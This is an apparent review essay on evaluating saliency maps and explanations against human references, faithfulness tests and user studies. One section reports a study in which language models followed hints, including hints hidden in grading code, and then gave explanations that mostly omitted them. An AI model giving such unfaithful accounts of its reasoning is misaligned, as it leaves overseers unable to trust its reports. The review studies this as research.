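In one "sufficient context" photograph, the model correctly predicted "snowmobile", but the saliency map highlighted the rider's helmet. In a "sufficient subset" photograph of a tractor, the map highlighted mainly the tyre. In a "confuser" photograph labelled "moped", the model predicted "motor scooter", so the label is at least as questionable as the prediction.

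Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist going through the groups for a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. They compared LIME maps with an outline of the lesion. The dermatologist tolerated a few cases in which the model seemed to rely on surrounding skin or on objects in the picture, but after seeing how many there were, said, "I would discard the model." Some of these objects appeared only in benign images in the dataset, so a model could use them to score well on that dataset and then fail in a clinic.

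The dermatologist did not treat every mismatch as an error, though. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion, so when a map covered the lesion and some surrounding skin, the model may have noticed changes that doctors miss. In a second session, a machine learning researcher used the groups to re-examine beer reviews from an earlier project. The researcher found predictions about a beer's appearance that relied on the single word "beautiful", and reviews with wrong or incomplete references, which had gone unnoticed the first time.

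These sessions involved one expert each, but they show that a mismatch can lead an expert to suspect a flaw in the model or in the reference. They don't establish that the flaw is real. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the errors of whichever saliency method it uses. If LIME was wrong about the skin model, the dermatologist rejected a sound model. Covering the suspicious objects and checking whether the predictions changed would have resolved much of the doubt.

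### GTX: blaming the saliency method

Ji, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *GTX*, draw the opposite conclusion from a mismatch. Their benchmark combines three sets of sensor readings from industrial plants under simulated attack, photographs of manufactured objects with defects, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The reference is a list of the attacked equipment for the plants, an outline of the defect for the photographs, and the answer to the question for SQuAD. The table gives their results for Integrated Gradients. The plant results are from the LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

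| Data | Share of the reference missed | Share of everything else marked |
|---|---|---|
| HAI (power generation) | 89% | 1% |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 66% | 53% |
| WADI (water distribution) | 71% | 33% |
| MVTec (defects) | 85% | 10% |
| SQuAD (questions) | 100% | 0% |

The benchmark also reports an F1 of 0.81 for SQuAD, but its formula cannot produce that score when the maps miss the whole reference, so the error rates are safer to rely on. On SWaT, the maps marked 53% of the features outside the reference but only 34% of those inside it, which is worse than marking features at random. Ji and colleagues conclude that existing saliency methods overlook the true explanatory features and need improvement.

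That conclusion requires the networks to have used those features. The researchers trained every network for only five epochs (passes through the data) at a very low learning rate and did not aim to tune them, so some may have learned the tasks poorly. On the plant data, even high accuracy would not show that a network had learned the task. Attacks make up less than 1% of the readings in HAI, so a network that labeled every reading normal would reach more than 99% accuracy without detecting any attacks.

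The references can also leave out evidence that a model used. An attack log is better evidence of what happened in the plant than an annotator's opinion, but it doesn't show which sensors the network used. When attackers change the flow of water, a network could detect the attack using only sensors further along. For SQuAD, the words that identify the answer are often in the question or next to the answer. A reader looking for the year a bridge opened relies on "opened" as much as on the year.

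In a footnote, Ji and colleagues distinguish explaining a prediction from patterns in the data from explaining it from patterns the model has learned, and say that their benchmark concerns the data. Under that definition, a miss is a failure to identify what caused the label. But the definition does not support their further claim that misses undermine a method's ability to identify what contributed to the model's decision.

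### Removing the evidence and running the model again

Faithfulness tests drop the human reference and experiment on the model. Two common ones apply the earlier ideas of a comprehensive and a sufficient highlight to the model, with its predicted probability in place of a reader's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues included both in ERASER. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for input $x$, and let $H$ be the highlight:

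$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus H)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(H)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability after removing the highlighted parts, and a large drop means the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted parts remain, and a value near zero means those parts were enough for the prediction.

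Suppose the X-ray classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95. Covering the marker lowers this to 0.30, and showing only the marker gives 0.90, so the marker has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Covering the outlined part of the lung gives 0.93, and showing only that part gives 0.35, so its comprehensiveness is 0.02 and its sufficiency is 0.60. The map that highlights the marker does better on both tests, although its IoU was 0.

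The main weakness of these tests is that removing part of an input creates something unlike the training data. The probability may drop just because the input is unusual, such as an X-ray with a black rectangle or a sentence with half its words missing. The tests can also miss duplicated evidence, as in the review that contains "great" twice. If the hospital used two identical markers, covering one might not change the probability. The results also depend on the filler (black, grey or blurred pixels) and the length of the highlight, since removing more of an input usually lowers the probability more.

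Removal tests can also disagree with each other. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven saliency methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. A deletion test removed the highest-scoring pixels from photographs, and an insertion test added them to a blank image. When 15% of the pixels were removed or added, a method called TAM ranked first on insertion but fifth on deletion. So whether one method counts as more faithful than another can depend on the test, much as whether it counts as more plausible depends on the reference. The tests still have the advantage of measuring something about the model.

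### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. Separately, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. A map that describes what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

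Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still looked much the same. They traced edges in the picture, somewhat as an edge detector does without a trained model. This is a serious problem for human references, because a map that traces an object's edges can overlap well with a person's outline of it.

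Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, point out that passing a randomisation check doesn't justify full trust in an explanation method, although failing one reveals a problem. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless patterns would pass easily, since new weights would give new patterns. Randomisation can therefore rule out some methods, but it can't show that the rest mark the right parts of an input.

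### References known by construction

Researchers can also build the inputs, as with the coloured squares, so that they know where the evidence is. Bang and colleagues knew where the shortcut was and confirmed with a separate accuracy test that the network depended on it. The 93.7% score on the square is therefore good evidence that plain gradients can locate a shortcut of this kind, but it doesn't show that they could separate two adjacent pieces of evidence.

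Fresz and colleagues use mosaics, an approach from earlier work. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and compute a map for the target class. The basic score is the share of positive importance that falls on the target photographs. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 0.5.

This design handles shortcuts well. If a network recognises a breed of dog by the snow behind it, the snow is inside the target photograph, so marking it raises the map's score. But the score doesn't measure whether the map marked the right part of the photograph. The design also assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class, but one of the mosaics combines the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, which look very similar. A network that processes the whole grid may also combine information from different photographs.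 Fresz and colleagues describe other researchers' stricter variant, which prevents this by giving each part of the grid its own output.

CLEVR-XAI uses questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The software that draws each scene records which pixels belong to each object, so nobody has to outline them. But someone has to decide which objects count as evidence. To answer "What colour is the small sphere?", a network has to find the small sphere, perhaps by comparing it with a larger one. A reference could reasonably include only the small sphere or both spheres. Even with exact pixel boundaries, the reference assumes that the network solved the problem as its designers expected.

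FunnyBirds (2023) goes further towards removing that assumption. It consists of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. They then compare this change with the beak's weight in the saliency map. The reference therefore comes from the network's behaviour, and the altered image is a complete picture with no grey hole where the beak was.

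A constructed bird with five or so clearly separate parts is much simpler than a real photograph or hospital record, and a method that ranks the parts correctly may still fail when the evidence is spread across the input. Removing one part at a time also has the same problem with duplicated evidence as any deletion test. A constructed reference is excellent for exposing a bad method, but a good score on one is only moderate evidence that the method will work on a different model and task.

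### Explanations that omit the real reason

The X-ray example shows that an explanation's plausibility need not match its faithfulness. Evidence from language models suggests that the two often differ, at least for written explanations. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked each question again with a hint that pointed to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." When a model switched to the suggested answer, they took the hint to be the cause and asked the model for its reasons. They counted the explanation as faithful only if the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

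The table gives the share of explanations that did so in response to a general question about the model's reasons. The figures come from 1,000 changed answers per hint for Llama and Qwen and 50 for the other two models.

| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 36% | 66% | 54% | 68% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 9% | 14% | 26% | 54% |
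| An answer hidden in markup | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| An answer hidden in grading code | 3% | 14% | 14% | 4% |

Another language model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the hint, and it agreed with human raters about 93% of the time. Explanations left out the hint partly because of how the question was worded. When the researchers asked Llama for the true reason and told it to list any external hints separately, the acknowledgment rate for unauthorised answers rose from 9% to 48%. All four models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

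The person named in the hint also mattered. Llama's explanations credited a Stanford professor 21% of the time but a taxi driver only 2% of the time, even though the hint had changed the answer in every case counted. The explanations may favour reasons people would find respectable. If so, a reference that rewards such reasons more heavily would penalise explanations less for leaving out the real ones.

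Alon and colleagues found that explanations frequently omit a known cause, but they did not ask anyone how convincing the explanations were. It is a reasonable assumption that fluent text is persuasive, but the study did not test it. The study evaluated written explanations rather than saliency maps, although the researchers used saliency scores to improve the explanations. They computed how much each word of the question had influenced the answer, then increased the model's attention to the influential words while it wrote its explanation. Llama's rate of acknowledging the professor rose from 36% to 48%, and its rate of acknowledging hints in grading code rose from 3% to 11%. The scores apparently contained some information about the real cause that the ordinary explanations left out.

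High overlap with people's highlights does not rule out this kind of omission. In Muscato and colleagues' experiment on HateXplain, two measures of that overlap were almost uncorrelated with each other, so there is little reason to expect either to replace a test of the model itself.

### Training a model to match human regions

Researchers can train a model directly for overlap with a human reference. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL this way using 8,080 questions about images, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. Their saliency map adds up how much each part of the image contributed to the answer through the model's written reasoning. The alignment score is the share of the map's total weight inside the box.

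During training, the model produced eight responses to each question. Each response received a reward for a correct answer, the right format and alignment, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely. On held-out images, alignment rose from 19.3% for the original 7B model to 30.1%, and the share of maps whose highest point lay in the box rose from 24.5% to 38.6%.

The alignment reward accounts for a little under half of each gain, since a version trained the same way without it reached 25.3% and 32.6%. A model that looks in the right place probably also answers more questions correctly. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the alignment reward than without it, and a version trained on that reward alone came within 0.6% of the full version.

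Gong and colleagues' claim about faithfulness is weaker. They evaluate faithfulness by comparing the map with the human box, which assumes that agreement with people shows what the model used. Training can raise the score by making the model rely more on the boxed region, or by changing its internal workings so that the map shows the box while the answer still depends on other information. The second is possible because the map counts only direct contributions through the attention layers. Gong and colleagues accept that the map may not be the most faithful one available, and chose it partly because it takes little compute.

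The map did well in deletion and insertion tests, but those tests were run on the base model. The results may not hold after training that optimizes the map itself. It would help to repeat the tests on the trained model, and to cover the boxed region and check that the answers get worse. Without such checks, a higher alignment score after training shows that the training worked as designed, but it is not independent evidence of what the model uses.

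### Should plausibility be a goal at all?

Jin and colleagues think that researchers should neither rank explanation methods by plausibility nor train for it. They compare an explanation method to a microscope or an MRI scanner, which should show what is there. Although human labels are a fair standard for a model's predictions, which are meant to reproduce them, they are the wrong standard for explanations of how the model decides, because people decide differently.

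Jin and colleagues support this with a causal diagram. In it, the model and the explanation method produce the explanation. Plausibility depends on the explanation and human judgement, while faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model. They argue that once the explanation is fixed, plausibility and faithfulness are independent, so neither can indicate the other.

However, the diagram leaves out the influence of people's judgements on the training labels, and of the labels on the model. If that influence is strong enough to make the model use the same evidence as people, a plausible map is more likely to be accurate. But this makes plausibility evidence of accuracy only where there are separate grounds for believing that the model uses the same evidence as people, which is the premise the X-ray argument also depends on.

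Their practical worry concerns what they call misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept a prediction. Suppose an AI is right with probability $A$, a person working alone with probability $B$, and the person accepts the AI's suggestion with probability $a$. If plausibility has no connection with correctness, and acceptance depends only on plausibility, the accuracy of the two together is

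$$aA + (1-a)B$$

This is an average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. With $A = 0.8$, $B = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the result is 0.76, which is lower than the 0.8 the person would get by accepting every suggestion. If the explanations instead lead the person to accept 90% of correct suggestions and only 30% of wrong ones, and the person is equally accurate on every kind of case, the joint accuracy rises to about 0.87, which is better than either alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility is useful when it tracks correctness, so that explanations of wrong predictions look wrong, and they recommend measuring that relationship.

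The argument is sound given its assumptions, but people also use their own knowledge to judge an AI's suggestion. A doctor who knows that a patient has no fever may reject a diagnosis even if the heatmap is convincing. The theorem therefore limits what plausible explanations can contribute, but it doesn't limit what a person and an AI can achieve together.

A defender of plausibility could also argue that even a faithful explanation is useless if nobody understands it. Jin and colleagues agree that plausible features help people understand a map, but deny that they are necessary. In their example, a classifier recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heatmap highlighting the flower may puzzle the user, but adding text that names the flower makes the classifier's reason clear. Users often need to understand bad reasons like this one.

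In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal. They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A system built to be plausible therefore serves a different purpose from the user's, and they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The objection is strongest against explanations optimised to persuade. It is weaker against training like Gong and colleagues', which aims to change what the model uses, provided that someone then checks whether it has changed.

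## Whether agreement with people predicts what helps users

An annotator is given a label or chooses one, then marks the parts of the input that justify it. A user starts from the model's output and may want to predict what the model will do next, catch its mistakes, learn the task, or contest a decision. A saliency map can closely match the annotator's marks and still be of little use for any of these purposes.

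Suppose a city uses an image classifier to refuse licences for wolves, and it refuses one for a husky because the photograph shows the dog in snow. An annotator who marks the evidence in this picture would probably outline the animal. The people who deal with the system need other things:

- The engineer who maintains it wants to predict its behaviour and needs to see that it reacts to snow.
- The clerk who checks refusals wants to catch errors and needs the evidence against "wolf" as well as the evidence for it. A highlight on the muzzle could make this refusal look sound.
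- A trainee who is learning to tell the animals apart needs features that really differ between them, whether or not the classifier uses them.
- The owner wants to contest the refusal and needs to know what would have reversed it, such as a photograph taken on grass.

A single reference annotation can't serve both users, because the engineer needs it to include the snow and the trainee needs it to leave the snow out. Judging maps by faithfulness doesn't solve this, since even a perfectly faithful map of this classifier would mislead the trainee.

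### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested the engineer's need with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. The main analyses cover about 240 people in each of three scenarios. Participants studied five images at a time, each with the classifier's prediction and, in most groups, a saliency map. After each of three such sessions, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without any maps, so they had to have learned a rule. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for image $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ are people's predictions after studying $K$ images with and without maps, the usefulness of a method is

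$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

One classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily distinguish. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and foxes, half the predictions shown were wrong, so being able to recognize the animals didn't help. The table gives the utility over all three sessions, where 1 means no benefit.

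| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| What catches the eye (made without the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last husky session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. A map had to draw attention to the snow or grass to help here, so the most useful maps would probably have scored low against a reference outline of the animal. Colin and colleagues didn't compute such scores, but they cite earlier work in which scores against human annotations did not correlate with how well the maps helped people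 make decisions.

Faithfulness scores didn't predict usefulness either. Across methods and scenarios, scores on a deletion test had a weak and possibly negative relation to utility. But the comparison covered only six methods, which also differ in how cluttered and sharp their maps look.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look but not what to look for. If the classifier relies on the ears, a user still has to work out whether it responds to their width or their pointed tips. As evidence, they found that methods helped less when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike.

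### How accurate a map has to be

To avoid differences between explanation methods, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made their own heatmaps for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where the peak or valley was, but not which of the two it was. Participants got feedback on 20 training curves and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

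The four groups differed only in how far the researchers shifted the highlighted region from the true one. If the two regions have the same length and a share $o$ of the shifted region still covers the true one, their IoU is $o/(2-o)$.

| Share of highlight on the true region | IoU | Decisions predicted correctly | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
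| 85% | 0.74 | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.38 | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Dropping from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, which suggests a threshold above 70%.

ERASER counts a predicted phrase as a match if its IoU is above 0.5, yet here people performed close to chance at an IoU of 0.54, even though the reference marked exactly what the AI used. A badly placed highlight probably matters less in photographs, because a viewer can still recognise a dog from it. The curves used here were designed to prevent that kind of recognition.

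Even with perfect maps, only 23 of the 51 participants in the 100% group predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern afterwards. Asking users whether an explanation helped is not a safe substitute for testing them. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% in the two groups that did barely better than chance.

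### Catching the model's mistakes

If agreement with people made saliency maps useful, highlights drawn by people should be the most useful. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, came close to testing this. They had 40 people answer questions about short passages from SQuAD and either highlight the words that explained their answer or explain it in writing. Another 136 people judged eight answers, four of them wrong, as right or wrong. Each of these people saw one kind of explanation or none, with about 15 people per group. The researchers told all of them that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

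Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the maps from two saliency methods. The human highlights scored 1.2 points higher than Integrated Gradients on a five-point scale. But participants found highlighting only the answer in the passage just as helpful, and trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the highlight groups.

Nor did the human highlights help people judge the answers:

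| What participants saw | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 81% |
| No highlight | 79% |
| Conservative LRP, another gradient-based method | 73% |
| Human highlights | 72% |
| The answer highlighted in the passage | 72% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to detect modest effects. So the study doesn't show that human highlights do harm, but it also provides no evidence that the explanation that looked more helpful was more useful.

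Across all the groups, including those who read written explanations, people correctly judged 95% of the AI's right answers but only 52% of its wrong ones. People who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.26), as did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues point out that half of the answers were wrong, which gave an advantage to people who distrusted the AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the correlation with trust could well reverse.

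They suspect an "explanation confirmation bias," in which people approve of a highlight because it marks the words they would have marked themselves. They noticed this bias in themselves when they looked over the machine maps before the study. An overlap score also compares a map with the words people would mark, so a high score may identify the maps that people are most inclined to accept, whether or not the answer is right.

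Human highlights may also fail to help because they tell people what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve a person's decision beyond what they would manage without it. It reanalyses an earlier study in which people worked with an AI and saw various explanations, some of them made by experts. Nearly every type of explanation had almost no such value for judging the sentiment of reviews. Most people can find the praise in a review themselves, and those are the words that annotators mark. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

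Expert highlights are likely to be more useful for learning, because trainees lack knowledge that experts have. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task when they later worked alone. Comparing explanations with a reference made by experts could catch such errors, and it suits trainees because they need to learn about buildings rather than about the model. None of the experiments in this section tested whether explanations help people contest a decision.

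### Recognising the label from a few words

The best evidence for human references comes from *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2024). They took 100 film reviews and 100 news items that a language model had classified correctly, and showed 400 workers only the 5 to 40 words that a saliency method had ranked highest, with dots replacing the other words. The workers guessed the label, and a method scored well if most of the five workers who saw each text guessed correctly.

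The table compares their scores with two published results for film reviews: AUPRC scores against human highlights from ERASER, and comprehensiveness scores from the removal test.

| Method | Score, film reviews | Score, news | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | not reported | 0.17 |
| Plain gradients | 79.5 | 72.9 | 0.385 | 0.11 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 | 0.417 | 0.28 |
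| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 | 0.259 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 0.280 | 0.32 |

On film reviews, the two methods that agreed best with human highlights also helped workers most, while LIME was near the random baseline on both measures but did best on the removal test. Agreement with people therefore predicted what helped these workers better than the removal test did. But the comparison covers only three methods and a random baseline, and the AUPRC scores come from a different network.

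The result is also less surprising than it looks, because guessing a label from a few words is the annotators' task in reverse. Guessing the label is the same as guessing the model's output only when the model is right. Lu and colleagues recruited another 400 workers for texts that the model had misclassified. With the five top words from Integrated Gradients, workers recognised the true topic of 50 of 100 news items, so for half the items the words led them away from the model's answer.

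Workers sometimes did worse when they saw more words. They recognised one review as negative from 5 and from 10 words but not from 20, 30 or 40, perhaps because the added words included "well". With Integrated Gradients, this kind of reversal occurred in 28 of the 100 film reviews. Overlap scores are higher when a map covers the whole reference, but a reader who sees only the marked words may do better with fewer.

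### How people misread highlights

A user also has to read the map correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with the words randomly shaded in different strengths of red. People rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model, which the strength of the red already showed.

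Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the maps as intended, but other things affected the ratings too. People rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They rated words in longer sentences as less important. Ratings gradually rose over the session, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour justified. One participant gave a full stop a 3 although "the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter.

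Two further studies tested how general this is, one with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and one with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length had an effect in all three studies, but a word's sentiment had an effect only in the first. The evidence that people substitute their own opinion for the model's is therefore weaker, although participants' comments in the German study also suggested that they do.

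*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) finds that the importance shown for nearby words can change how people read a word, for instance when the two form a phrase. The paper presents this as proof that the effect exists in one common setting, not as a measure of how often it occurs.

A plain highlight avoids some of these problems because it has no shades to confuse, but a long word still takes up more space than a short one. In the film review "the story was not very interesting", a map could correctly mark "not" and "interesting", and a reader might still come away thinking mainly of "interesting". The overlap score could still be perfect, because it doesn't measure what the reader understood. Some of the distortion can be fixed, since Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length and that adjusting the colours reduced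 the drift over the session.

### Stating which question the map answers

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that many maps are hard to judge because nobody has said what question they answer. They sort questions by whether they concern one class ("Why husky?") or compare it with an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a specific class or a broader group ("Why dog?"). Fur texture may be a good answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but irrelevant to "Why dog and not cat?"

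This would be easy to apply to human references. Annotators could answer the comparison directly and mark only what separates the two breeds, which would solve the problem with whole-animal outlines in the pet dataset described earlier. Elisha and colleagues don't do this, however. They propose four new faithfulness tests, which use no human marks. For a map of the regions that favour class $B$ over class $A$, one test blacks out the top-ranked share $\alpha$ of the image, from 10% to 90%, and measures the area under the curve of

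$$f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two classes and $x_\alpha$ is the altered image. If the map is right, removing the evidence for $B$ should leave $A$ ahead. But $A$ is the model's top prediction, so it is ahead to begin with, and a map that marked only empty background could also leave it there.

A method called IIA ranked first on all four tests for every model and dataset. It ranked third on CDROP, an older test, which the researchers take as a sign that CDROP is flawed. Three of the four researchers had helped develop IIA, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

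The proposal assumes that users have a definite question in mind and that it fits one of these types. Both assumptions are plausible, and research on how people explain things to each other supports the emphasis on comparisons. But Elisha and colleagues ran no user study, so they don't show that people ask these questions or understand a model better when the map fits their question. The types also leave out the owner's question about what would have reversed the decision.

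### Scoring against experts' criteria

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) focuses on users who are specialists. It grades language models' written explanations on seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis. Experts agree on a list of criteria for each task rather than marking every example. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk.

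An AI research tool drafted the lists from the literature, and ten experts removed, added and refined criteria until they were satisfied. Because the experts were correcting a draft, there is the same risk that it influenced what they accepted.

To score an explanation, a language model splits it into $n$ separate claims, groups them by criterion, and judges how well each group fits. A claim's value $a_i$ is 1 for a complete fit, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none, taking the best result if it belongs to several groups. The score is the average:

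$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

The claim "The patient is at risk as they are 72 years old" gets 1. The same claim about a 64-year-old may get 0.5, because age is relevant but 64 is below the experts' threshold. If the explanation about the 72-year-old adds a claim about the patient's demeanour that fits none of the experts' criteria, that claim gets 0 and the average falls to 0.5. Like precision, the score penalises irrelevant claims but not missing ones, so an explanation that mentioned only age could still get 1.

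The checks on this procedure are modest. Six doctoral students in machine learning reviewed 35 examples, and each expert reviewed 10 to 20 claims. They largely agreed with the automatic labels, though the instructions needed extra work for medical claims that combined several symptoms.

T-FIX assumes that expert users need explanations built on experts' criteria. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants to check a prediction quickly against familiar signs. But when Havaldar and colleagues compared the scores of six language models' explanations with the accuracy of their answers, most correlations were small or not significant. They conclude that accurate models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning, but the result could equally mean that the written explanations don't reflect what the models relied on.

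Either way, an explanation that cites the right criteria gives a doctor little reason to believe the prediction. Havaldar and colleagues leave the effect on practitioners' decisions to future work. A trial of that effect would have to include wrong predictions, since a doctor may be least likely to question a mistaken sepsis warning when it comes with the reasons a colleague would have given.
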